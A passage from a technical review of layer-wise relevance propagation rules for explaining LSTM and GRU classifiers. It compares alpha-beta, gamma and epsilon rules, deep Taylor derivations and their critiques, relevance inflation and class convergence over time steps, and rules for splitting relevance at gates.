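| LRP-0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 | 2 | −1 |
| Generalised gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | −0.36 | 1.36 |
| Generalised gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The generalised gamma rule also limits how much cancellation can inflate relevance. The favoured group can receive at most $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ times the neuron's relevance, which is 2 times for $\gamma = 1$ and 5 times for $\gamma = 0.25$. Unlike alpha-2-beta-1, the rule gives a tiny opposing contribution a tiny share of the relevance. In theory, this makes it a better fit for tanh layers than either alpha-beta setting. However, the 2021 paper applied it to a convolutional network, with $\gamma = 0.25$ in layers 1 to 17 and $\gamma = 0$ above them, so using it in an LSTM is an extrapolation.

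Gibaru and Nyiri instead let the weights vary from neuron to neuron. The more active a neuron is compared with the most active one in its layer, the more of its relevance goes to its positive contributions. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, this version scored highest for faithfulness among the rules they tested. But when both weights lie between 0 and 1 in their convention, negative contributions receive relevance of the same sign as positive ones, so the map no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

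### Deriving alpha-1-beta-0 by deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues left open whether anything beyond plausibility justified their rules. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) offered a derivation of alpha-1-beta-0, which they call the $z^+$-rule.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the slope at that point times the distance moved. If the function is zero at the reference point (a root point), only these products remain, and each can serve as one input's share of the function's value. Finding a good root for an entire network is hard, so Montavon and colleagues expand the relevance of each neuron separately.

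Take a ReLU neuron $k$ and suppose its relevance is proportional to its activation:

$$R_k = c_k \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

While the neuron is active, the slope with respect to $a_j$ is $c_k w_{jk}$. Expanding around a root point with activations $\tilde a_j$ gives the shares

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = c_k w_{jk}\,(a_j - \tilde a_j)$$

There are no higher-order terms, because an active ReLU neuron is linear in its inputs. What remains is to choose the root. Montavon and colleagues shrink all inputs with positive weights by the same fraction $t$ and leave the others alone, until the neuron's sum reaches zero. Solving for that fraction gives

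$$t = \frac{\sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}$$

where $w_{ik}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. An input with a positive weight has moved by $t\,a_j$, and the others have not moved at all, so

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = c_k\, w_{jk}^+ a_j\, t = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}\, R_k$$

which is alpha-1-beta-0. For contributions of +4, +1 and −3 without a bias, $t$ is 2/5. Shrinking the positive contributions by 40% leaves 2.4, 0.6 and −3, which add up to zero. The amounts removed are 1.6, 0.4 and 0, exactly the shares in the earlier table.

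Other roots produce other rules. Shrinking every input toward zero gives LRP-0, and moving to the nearest root in ordinary distance gives what Montavon and colleagues call the $w^2$-rule, which divides relevance by squared weights. Here are all of them for activations of 4, 1 and 3 with weights of 1, 1 and −1:

| How to reach the root | Contributions at the root | Shares | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
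| Shrink all inputs | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 1, −3 | LRP-0 |
| Shrink only inputs with positive weights | 2.4, 0.6, −3 | 1.6, 0.4, 0 | Alpha-1-beta-0 |
| Move to the nearest root | 3.33, 0.33, −3.67 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | $w^2$-rule |

Montavon and colleagues choose among the roots mainly by asking which inputs are possible. Activations cannot be negative after a ReLU layer, and the root for alpha-1-beta-0 always respects that. The root for LRP-0 does too, but they also want a map without negative values. They acknowledge that this requirement assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. That assumption may suit a detector that measures how much of an object is in a picture, but it suits a clinical classifier much less, because one reading often supports a diagnosis while another counts against it.

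The derivation also depends on several conditions:

- The neuron is a ReLU neuron, so its output is never negative.
- The activations that feed it are not negative either. Otherwise, a positive weight would no longer guarantee a positive contribution.
- The bias is zero or negative. With a bias of +4, the example neuron would have a sum of 6 and $t$ would be 6/5, so the root would need negative activations. For ready-trained networks with positive biases, Montavon and colleagues treat each such bias as an extra neuron that receives relevance.
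- The factor $c_k$ is positive and stays roughly constant as the activations move to the root. In a deep network it depends on the layers above, and Montavon and colleagues argue that it changes only weakly.

An LSTM violates most of these conditions. Its hidden values come from tanh and can be negative, its biases are unconstrained, and the products of gates and signals need a separate expansion. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule can still be applied to an LSTM, but this derivation does not justify doing so.

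The algorithm that Montavon and colleagues give for alpha-1-beta-0 also depends on the condition on activations. It sets negative weights to zero and then applies LRP-0, which works after a ReLU layer. But if the activations are 4, −1 and 3 and the weights are 1, −1 and −1, the contributions are again +4, +1 and −3. Setting the negative weights to zero removes the contribution of +1, so the shares become 2, 0 and 0 instead of 1.6, 0.4 and 0. Negative activations with positive weights are also a problem, because their contributions stay in the denominator and can cancel the positive ones. For a tanh layer, the code has to sort the contributions by sign rather than the weights.

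Alpha-2-beta-1 has no such derivation and is supported only by experience with images. Montavon and colleagues found that it worked well on the CaffeNet network, but gave maps that were too sparse on GoogleNet and a large amount of negative relevance on handwritten digits. They also conceded that the older LRP rules produced sharper maps than theirs and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and they left explaining this to future work.

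### Objections to the derivation

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, accept the arithmetic for one neuron but dispute its extension from one layer to many. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space. The slopes change when a neuron switches on or off, so an expansion around a root on the other side of that boundary is no longer exact. This isn't a problem for a single neuron, because its sum stays positive all the way to the root. In a deep network, moving the activations to the root also changes other neurons, which may change $c_k$. Sixt and Landgraf prove that every root must lie in the same linear region as the actual activations, even when the decomposition is applied layer by layer.

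None of the usual rules includes a check that the root lies in the same linear region as the input. To see whether this matters, Sixt and Landgraf built a three-layer ReLU network with ten inputs and random weights, and computed the roots for 1,000 random inputs. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, which is necessary for lying in the same region. The share was below 100% for every rule they tested, including alpha-1-beta-0. They did not train the network, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee. The experiment doesn't measure how large the resulting errors are in a trained network, although they expect deeper networks to do worse because the number of regions grows rapidly with depth.

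Their other main objection is that the roots can be chosen too freely. If the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, which is closely related to Gradient×Input. If the roots move with the input, as they do for alpha-1-beta-0, how they move affects the relevance in the layers below. The theory hardly restricts that movement, so a suitable choice of roots could justify any map. This objection seems to me the more damaging one, because a more accurate expansion would not answer it.

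Sixt and Landgraf's criticism of the condition on biases is less convincing, because it concerns a reference point that the derivation of alpha-1-beta-0 does not use. Montavon and colleagues argue that non-positive biases guarantee a root at the origin. Sixt and Landgraf correctly reply that with a bias of −1, the neuron's output and slope are both zero at the origin, so the origin cannot serve as a reference point. The derivation instead uses the point where the sum first reaches zero and takes the slope from the active side.

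Sixt and Landgraf also show how a map can look right for the wrong reason. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests explanations on questions about pictures of simple objects, where the relevant object is known. Alpha-1-beta-0, which is equivalent to Excitation Backpropagation when applied in all layers, did particularly well at highlighting that object. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. Explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one left the maps visually unchanged, but asking a different question clearly changed them. An LSTM encodes the question, and the network combines that encoding with the image features before the final layers. The maps could therefore pick out the object the question is about without reflecting the evidence for the answer.

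Gibaru and Nyiri derive the rules without Taylor expansions, using ideas from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one place to another under constraints. They treat relevance as a flow that must be conserved at every hidden neuron, and look for the flow whose proportions at each neuron are closest to a chosen reference. The solution is LRP-0 if the reference consists of the signed contributions, and alpha-1-beta-0 if it consists of only the positive ones. A weighted mixture of the positive and negative contributions gives the other alpha-beta rules.

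This puts the rules in a common framework and makes conservation an explicit requirement, which is how Gibaru and Nyiri arrive at their correction for missing signs. It doesn't help in choosing between the rules, because the solution always matches the reference's proportions exactly, so choosing a reference amounts to choosing a rule. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem neither singles out a reference nor guarantees a faithful map, and they compare the rules experimentally.

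## Choosing rule settings for a recurrent network

In a recurrent network that reads 100 time steps, LRP applies its rule 100 times in a row, so a rule that works well at one neuron can still produce a poor map. Alpha-2-beta-1 can inflate relevance during the backward pass, and alpha-1-beta-0 can erase the differences between the maps for different classes.

### How alpha-2-beta-1 inflates relevance

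At a single neuron, alpha-2-beta-1 can triple the absolute size of the relevance without changing the net amount. Leaving biases aside, the same limit holds for a whole layer:

$$\sum_j |R_j| \;\le\; \sum_j \sum_k |R_{j\leftarrow k}| \;=\; (\alpha+\beta) \sum_k |R_k|$$

Over $T$ recurrent steps, the total absolute relevance can grow by a factor of up to $(\alpha+\beta)^T$, which is $3^T$ for alpha-2-beta-1, while the net relevance stays constant.

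Growth at the full rate needs only two neurons. Suppose both have positive activations, and each contributes positively to its own next value and negatively to the other's. This is a plausible arrangement for a two-class model in which one neuron tracks the evidence for each class. Ignoring the inputs, a relevance of 1 at the first neuron develops as follows:

| Steps back | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Net sum | Absolute total |
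| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 122 | −121 | 1 | 243 |
| 10 | 29,525 | −29,524 | 1 | 59,049 |

Comparing the map's total with the score would not reveal this. The analyst has to track the absolute total at each time step.

The formula is an inequality because messages of opposite sign can cancel when they reach the same lower neuron. If neuron 1 contributes positively to both next values and neuron 2 negatively to both, the relevances become 2 and −1 after one step and stay there. At the second step, neuron 1 receives 4 from one neuron and −2 from the other, which sum to 2.

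In wide layers, positive and negative contributions usually cancel to a large extent. Suppose each neuron receives $n$ contributions of equal size, half positive and half negative, randomly arranged. The random part of the relevance then changes by a factor of about $(\alpha+\beta)/\sqrt{n}$ per step. For alpha-2-beta-1, this factor is 0.3 with 100 neurons, so the random part shrinks toward zero, but it grows with fewer than nine neurons. This estimate is rough because trained weights are not random and a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step.

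The memory of an LSTM lacks this protection. Each cell state is the sum of just two terms, the memory retained from the same cell's previous state and the new content. Suppose a cell starts at 1.0 with its forget gate fully open, and each of ten steps adds −0.01, leaving 0.9. If the final state has a relevance of 1, LRP-0 gives 1.11 to the initial memory and −0.011 to each of the ten additions. Alpha-2-beta-1 gives 1,024 to the initial memory, −1 to the latest addition, −2 to the one before, and so on up to −512 for the earliest, although all ten had the same effect. LRP-0 or the epsilon rule is therefore safer for this sum, whatever rule is used for the weighted connections.

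### How alpha-1-beta-0 loses the class

Alpha-1-beta-0 cannot inflate relevance, since its $\alpha+\beta$ is 1. It has a different weakness, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced to the way its layers combine. For one layer, the rule multiplies the relevances above by a matrix with the entries

$$Z_{jk} = \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+}$$

None of these entries is negative. A map is the product of all the layers' matrices and the starting relevances, and the choice of class affects only the starting relevances.

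Each further matrix mixes the columns of the product so far. Because the weights are non-negative, each mixture lies between the columns that went into it, so the columns draw closer together with every layer until they all point in the same direction. The product then has rank one, so it turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map.

Take two hidden neurons and use the same matrix at each step:

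$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Steps back | Class A, starting at neuron 1 | Class B, starting at neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five steps the two classes have practically the same relevances, even though they started at different neurons.

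Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero or orthogonal to another. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when their upper neurons draw on entirely separate sets of lower neurons. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence also matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became identical to within computer precision after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed this only a little.

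To measure the effect in trained image networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevances at the final layer with two random vectors, propagated both back, and computed the cosine similarity of the results (1 means the same direction). They used 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Every method reached at least 0.99 except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input. Alpha-1-beta-0 was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

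Sixt and colleagues found the same pattern in the maps. When they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the true one, the converging methods' maps barely changed, with a structural similarity very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Randomising the later layers' weights also had little effect on the converging methods' maps.

An experiment with DeepLIFT provides good evidence that the missing negative values cause the convergence. DeepLIFT's rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed only that interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well.

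Their proof does not cover alpha-2-beta-1, whose matrices contain negative entries, but the rule still converged in their measurements. Alpha-5-beta-4 converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. The estimate for wide layers may explain this, because the factor $(\alpha+\beta)/\sqrt{n}$ also describes how fast the difference between two maps with the same total shrinks. With 100 neurons, it is 0.1 for alpha-1-beta-0, 0.3 for alpha-2-beta-1 and 0.9 for alpha-5-beta-4. The cancellation that keeps alpha-2-beta-1 from exploding therefore also removes the information about the class, and raising beta to preserve that information makes the maps noisier.

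*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that this account and others like it describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that these maps represent the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each input. Under either account, a map that stays the same when the class changes cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

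### What convergence means for repeated weights

Sixt and colleagues expect recurrent networks to have the same problem, because unrolling turns them into feed-forward networks, but they did not test any recurrent networks. The rest of this argument is therefore inference.

In some ways, a recurrent network is closer to the theorem's assumptions than an image network is. The matrix at each step depends on the hidden state and on weights that never change between steps, so once the hidden state settles, the matrices are nearly the same, as in the two-neuron example. Using tanh instead of ReLU does not help, because alpha-1-beta-0 sorts contributions by sign and produces non-negative entries with any activation function. Gu and colleagues blamed ReLU and max-pooling for maps that ignored the class, which would make LSTMs safer, but Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation. An LSTM's maps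 can depend strongly on the class under the epsilon rule, but there is little reason to expect the same under alpha-1-beta-0.

The LSTM's memory slows convergence. If the forget gates are close to 1 and little new content arrives, each cell passes nearly all its relevance to its own earlier state. The columns are then almost orthogonal, close to the case the theorem excludes. If two cells each keep 99% of their relevance and exchange 1%, the difference between the relevance for two classes shrinks by only 2% per step, leaving 13% after 100 steps. Convergence in an LSTM probably depends on how much relevance leaves the memory and travels through the recurrent weights, where it mixes with that of other cells.

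If a map converges, the last few inputs can still have different relevances for different classes, but further back, one class's relevances become a multiple of the other's. An analyst can check for this by computing maps for two classes and comparing the early and late parts of the sequence separately, since comparing the whole maps might miss it.

### Rules for image networks

Researchers who work with image networks mostly use different rules at different depths, a combination known as a composite. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual composite, which applies LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below them. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using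 explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) uses the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the final layer of a tumour classifier and alpha-1-beta-0 in its convolutional layers. Many analysts also add a flat rule at the input, which divides a neuron's relevance evenly among its inputs.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared these choices by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the object. They adjusted for the size of the box, so that an evenly spread map scores 1 and higher is better. (They use the older sign convention, but the settings below follow the newer one.)

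| Rule | CaffeNet on Pascal VOC | VGG-16 on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 everywhere | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 everywhere | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| Composite with alpha-1-beta-0 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Composite with alpha-2-beta-1 | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Composite with alpha-2-beta-1 and flat rule | 2.72 | 1.90 |

The composites did best, and using one generally mattered more than the choice of alpha and beta. When one rule covered the whole network, alpha-2-beta-1 beat alpha-1-beta-0 on both datasets. The alpha-beta rules did worst on Pascal VOC, whose pictures often show objects of several classes, because they tended to highlight all the objects. LRP-0 fell behind on the deeper VGG-16, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to gradients that become more erratic with depth. The test counts only positive relevance, so it doesn't show whether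 the negative relevance in any of these maps is correct.

A composite may also make convergence harder to see without preventing it. Sixt and colleagues found that composite maps of VGG-16 did change when they randomised the weights, but mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The fine detail within each region stayed the same because convergence began as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. In ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

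### Why LSTM studies use the epsilon rule

The main LSTM studies use the epsilon rule throughout. In their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues note that alpha-1-beta-0 is a common default for images, where it has no parameter to tune and gives purely positive maps. For convolutional networks that classify text, the epsilon rule with a small stabiliser worked well and gave signed maps. Explanations of sentiment and clinical classifiers need those signs, because an input often contains conflicting evidence. The epsilon rule also handles tanh neurons with negative outputs, for which the alpha-beta rule can reverse the sign of the relevance.

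This is fairly close to image practice, because composites use the epsilon rule in fully connected layers and the weighted connections of an LSTM are fully connected. Depth is more worrying, because LRP-0 did poorly in the deeper image network and an LSTM that reads 100 steps is much deeper than VGG-16. The LSTM's additive memory gives relevance a smoother path back than stacked convolutional layers do, but results from short sentences don't guarantee clean maps for long records.

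General advice on LRP can conflict with this. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents Zennit, a library that lets users assign a rule to each type of layer. It warns that LRP-0 and the epsilon rule, often the only variants a library provides, are not universally recommended. Matching rules to layers is sensible for recurrent models too, particularly when convolutional ReLU layers come before an LSTM. But no comparison like that of Kohlbrenner and colleagues seems to exist for the recurrent layers themselves.

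Few studies apply an alpha-beta rule to recurrent networks. In *Structuring Neural Networks for More Explainable Predictions*, Rieger, Chormai and colleagues used alpha-1-beta-0, which they called deep Taylor decomposition, in the hidden layers of several recurrent networks. Each network read a strip of three small pictures in 12 vertical slices. Two pictures belonged to one class and the third to another, and the network had to name the majority class. A good map should therefore assign relevance to the two matching pictures, wherever they are in the strip.

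Rieger and colleagues adapted the networks to the rule by using ReLU throughout, including in place of the LSTM's tanh functions, and keeping all biases at or below zero. On handwritten digits, the simplest recurrent network was right 98.12% of the time and the modified LSTM 98.50%. Their relevance maps differed far more. The simple network's relevance was concentrated on the last slices it processed, while the LSTM's was better balanced between the pictures, although some still fell on the picture that didn't match.

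Part of the simple network's bias may come from the way a non-negative rule distributes relevance. Suppose the current slice receives 20% of the remaining relevance at each step backward. The last four slices then receive 59% of the total, the middle four 24% and the first four 17%, regardless of their content. An LSTM can avoid this by keeping relevance in its memory until the backward pass reaches the step where the content entered.

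This experiment supports using alpha-1-beta-0, but only in a recurrent network built for that rule. Rieger and colleagues did not test the epsilon rule, alpha-2-beta-1 or a standard tanh LSTM, so their experiment can't show which rule is best.

### The gamma rule as an intermediate choice

How far the generalised gamma rule, which lies between LRP-0 and alpha-1-beta-0, inflates relevance depends on how much the contributions actually conflict. Here is the factor by which the absolute total grows at a single neuron:

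| Contributions | LRP-0 | Gamma = 0.25 | Gamma = 1 | Alpha-2-beta-1 | Alpha-1-beta-0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +4, +1, −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |
| +4, +1, −3 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 1.86 | 3 | 1 |
| +4, +1, −4.9 | 99 | 8.26 | 2.92 | 3 | 1 |

With gamma at 1, the factor never exceeds 3, and it is close to 1 where there is little disagreement.

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger gamma gives ReLU networks maps that are more robust and closer to Shapley values, especially when used in the lower layers. Shapley values average an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The advice about lower layers does not transfer directly to a recurrent network, where going deeper means going back in time. If gamma were larger at earlier time steps, the map would treat the same word differently at the start and end of a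 sentence. Using a single value for all time steps avoids this. A very large gamma brings back the convergence of alpha-1-beta-0, so it is worth comparing two classes again after every increase.

For a standard LSTM classifier, the epsilon rule with a small stabiliser is the best starting point, because it is the most used in published work and keeps evidence against the class. If its maps are too erratic, the generalised gamma rule is a reasonable next step, though it has had little testing in LSTMs. Analysts who publish a map should report the rule and parameters for each layer. Sarpong and Commey list modified propagation rules among the hidden choices that commonly lead to failed sanity checks.

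| Setting | What it keeps | What it discards | Sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epsilon rule, small stabiliser | Signs and relative sizes of contributions | Very little, apart from the biases' share | Huge positive and negative relevances that nearly cancel |
| Epsilon rule, large stabiliser | The strongest evidence | Relevance at neurons with weak or conflicting input | The inputs and biases together account for much less than the score |
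| Alpha-1-beta-0 | The sources of positive contributions | Counter-evidence and, over many steps, the class | Early relevances for two classes are multiples of each other |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 | Some negative relevance | The relative strength of positive and negative contributions | The absolute total rises steadily toward the start of the sequence |
| Generalised gamma, 0.25 to 1 | Signs, and relative sizes within each group | Part of the weight of opposing contributions | Erratic maps if gamma is too small, similar maps for all classes if it is too large |
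| Composite | Some dependence on the class from the epsilon layers | Class-specific detail in the alpha-beta layers | Changing the class rescales whole regions but leaves their detail unchanged |

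## Passing relevance through gates

The rules so far divide relevance across a weighted sum. An LSTM also multiplies a gate by a signal three times at every step, and LRP needs a separate rule for these products.

In a weighted sum, each input adds its own contribution, but a product can't be divided into separate contributions from its factors. LRP-0 can treat either factor as the weight of the other, but applying it to both counts the relevance twice, as occlusion and Gradient×Input do. The alpha-beta rules have the same problem because they only separate contributions by sign, and each factor's contribution is the whole product. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP*, a version of LRP for transformers, that the epsilon rule and alpha-1-beta-0 both violate conservation when two computed values are multiplied.

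### Four rules for a product

Let $a_g$ be the value of the gate, $a_s$ the value of the signal, and $R_p$ the relevance of their product. Researchers have tried four ways of dividing $R_p$ between the gate and the signal. The last column shows the result of each rule for a gate of 0.9, a signal of −0.8, and $R_p = 1$.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
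| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | $\dfrac{a_g}{a_g+a_s}R_p$ | $\dfrac{a_s}{a_g+a_s}R_p$ | 9 and −8 |
| Absolute-value | $\dfrac{\lvert a_g\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert+\lvert a_s\rvert}R_p$ | $\dfrac{\lvert a_s\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert+\lvert a_s\rvert}R_p$ | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Equal halves | $\tfrac12 R_p$ | $\tfrac12 R_p$ | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Arras and colleagues proposed signal-take-all in their 2017 sentiment paper. In their 2019 comparison of methods, they trace the proportional rule to work on machine translation by Ding and colleagues (2017) and to RUDDER, a reinforcement-learning method that was also tested with a rule splitting relevance into equal halves. Arras and colleagues added the absolute-value rule themselves.

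All four rules conserve relevance, but the proportional rule adds two numbers that the network multiplies. In the example, the gate and the signal nearly cancel, so the shares become very large, as they do under LRP-0. A stabiliser helps only if it is large enough to absorb much of the relevance. Arras and colleagues had to raise it from 0.001 to 0.2 in their experiments on film reviews before this rule became numerically stable. In the example, a stabiliser of 0.2 shrinks the shares to 3 and −2.67, and two thirds of the relevance disappears.

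The absolute-value rule prevents cancellation, but it still compares the sizes of two unlike quantities. If a forget gate of 0.9 multiplies a memory of 9, the gate gets 9% of the relevance. If the memory is 0.1 instead, the gate gets 90%, although it keeps nine tenths of the memory in both cases.

Some applied work avoids the products. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how long machinery will keep working, treats the LSTM's full backward pass as outside its scope. Instead, it divides the relevance among the input features in proportion to the absolute size of their weights. These proportions cannot explain an individual prediction because they are the same for every machine, whatever its sensors recorded.

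### The case for giving the signal everything

Signal-take-all gives the gate no relevance, but Arras and colleagues argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. Suppose a later neuron adds up two signals of 1, one behind a gate of 0.9 and the other behind a gate of 0.1, with weights of 1. The epsilon rule gives 90% of that neuron's relevance to the first gated product and 10% to the second. Signal-take-all then passes these amounts on to the signals, so the gates have determined how the relevance is split.

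This accounts for the gate's value but not for the current input and previous hidden state from which the network computed it. An input that opened a gate receives no relevance for doing so.

The other argument uses deep Taylor decomposition, which expands a neuron's relevance around a point where it is zero. In their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues model the relevance of a product as

$$R_p = c_p\,\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$$

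where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the sums that enter the gate and the signal, and $c_p$ is a factor that they treat as constant. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the product is zero only where $z_s = 0$. The nearest such point leaves $z_g$ unchanged and moves the signal to zero. The first-order terms of the expansion are then

$$R_g = c_p\,\sigma'(z_g)\tanh(0)\,(z_g - z_g) = 0, \qquad R_s = c_p\,\sigma(z_g)\tanh'(0)\,(z_s - 0) = c_p\,\sigma(z_g)\,z_s$$

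The expansion assigns no relevance to the gate, as the signal-take-all rule requires. But the signal's term contains $z_s$, while the relevance to divide contains $\tanh(z_s)$. At $z_s = 0.5$ the term is only 8% too large, but at $z_s = 2$, where tanh is close to its limit, it is more than twice the relevance available. Signal-take-all instead assigns the signal exactly $R_p$. The expansion therefore supports giving the relevance to the signal, but it overestimates the amount when the signal is saturated.

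The match is exact if the identity function or ReLU replaces tanh, as in the modified LSTM that Rieger and colleagues built. It is also exact for the forget gate of a standard LSTM, because that gate multiplies the stored memory without a tanh. The approximation affects only the products with the input and output gates.

Deep Taylor decomposition can also justify splitting relevance equally between the gate and the signal. Achtibat and colleagues expand the product around its actual values instead of around a zero. Each factor then has a first-order term of $a_g a_s$, so the two terms sum to twice the product, and a constant of $-a_g a_s$ corrects the total. Dividing that constant equally leaves each factor with half the product. They reach the same answer with Shapley values. If both factors start at zero, the product stays at zero until the second factor is set to its actual value, so the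 second factor gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each factor half. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore yields signal-take-all from one expansion point and equal halves from another, which illustrates Sixt and Landgraf's objection that the theory leaves the choice of expansion point too free.

### Signal-take-all in a GRU

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. It has no separate memory cell and only two gates, a reset gate $r_t$ and an update gate $u_t$:

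$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r), \qquad u_t = \sigma(W_u x_t + U_u h_{t-1} + b_u)$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big), \qquad h_t = u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-u_t)\odot \tilde h_t$$

The new hidden state is a mixture of the old one and a candidate $\tilde h_t$. (Some papers swap the roles of $u_t$ and $1-u_t$.) Arras and colleagues allow for this design by counting one minus a sigmoid as a gate too. With signal-take-all for the products and the epsilon rule for the sums, the backward pass through one step goes as follows:

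1. Divide the relevance of $h_t$ between the two terms of the mixture, in proportion to their values.
2. Pass each term's whole share to its signal, which is $h_{t-1}$ for the first term and $\tilde h_t$ for the second. The update gate gets nothing.
3. Divide the candidate's relevance among $x_t$, the product $r_t \odot h_{t-1}$ and the bias.
4. Pass the share of $r_t \odot h_{t-1}$ to $h_{t-1}$. The reset gate gets nothing.
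5. Add up the two amounts that have reached $h_{t-1}$ and continue with the previous step.

For example, a hidden neuron might have an old state of 0.5, an update gate of 0.8 and a candidate of 0.9. Its new state is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. If its relevance is also 0.58, the old state gets 0.40 and the candidate gets 0.18. If two thirds of the candidate's weighted sum came from the current input and the rest from the old state, the input receives 0.12 of the candidate's share and the old state receives the other 0.06, bringing its total to 0.46.

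Raising an update gate preserves more of the old state and lets in less of the candidate. A reading that raised the gate may have determined the outcome, yet it gets no relevance for its effect on the gate.

### The Moneybag experiment

Arras and colleagues built a task in which this omission matters. An agent moves left or right along a one-dimensional grid that contains a bag and some coins. At the end of the episode, it receives a reward only for the coins it collected after picking up the bag. Four binary features describe each step: whether the agent has the bag, collects a coin, moves left, or moves right. An LSTM reads the whole sequence and predicts the final reward, and LRP then divides that prediction among the steps.

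The network used a simplified memory cell with an input gate but no forget or output gate. The cell input received only data from the current step, and the input gate received only the memory cells' outputs from the previous step. The trained network stored the fact that the agent had the bag and used it to open the input gate of a learned coin counter, so the bag affected the prediction through the gate.

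Under signal-take-all, the coins received relevance but the bag did not. Under the proportional rule and equal halves, the bag and the moves that led to it also received relevance. In an episode without the bag, the coins received no relevance, which is correct because they earned nothing.

In an invented example, the counter's gate is 0.1 before the agent has the bag and 0.9 afterwards, and each coin produces a signal of 1. Three coins collected after the bag add 2.7 to the counter, compared with 0.3 without the bag. Signal-take-all gives each coin 0.9 and the bag nothing, although the bag raised the total by 2.4. Equal halves gives each coin 0.45 and sends the remaining 1.35 back through the gates, where it can reach the bag.

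Both maps conserve relevance, so comparing each map's total with the score would not reveal the problem. A clinical classifier could easily contain the same pattern. If an early diagnosis makes the network take later blood tests into account, signal-take-all may assign the whole score to the blood tests and none to the diagnosis.

The experiment does not show that the proportional rule is better in general, because the simplified cell suits it. The cell input is a scaled sigmoid and therefore always positive, so the gate and the signal can never cancel, and the absolute-value rule would give identical shares. The deep Taylor argument for signal-take-all doesn't apply here because a product of two sigmoids is never zero, and Arras and colleagues suggest that such cells need a different rule. They also show maps of individual episodes rather than averages over many. A little of the relevance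 sent through the gates never reached an input. Most of this loss occurred at the input gate of the first step, which has no earlier outputs to pass relevance to.

### What it costs to send relevance into a gate

On standard LSTMs the ranking reverses, and signal-take-all is far better than the other three rules at identifying the inputs that matter. Cancellation explains why the proportional rule fails, but not why the equal-halves rule does.

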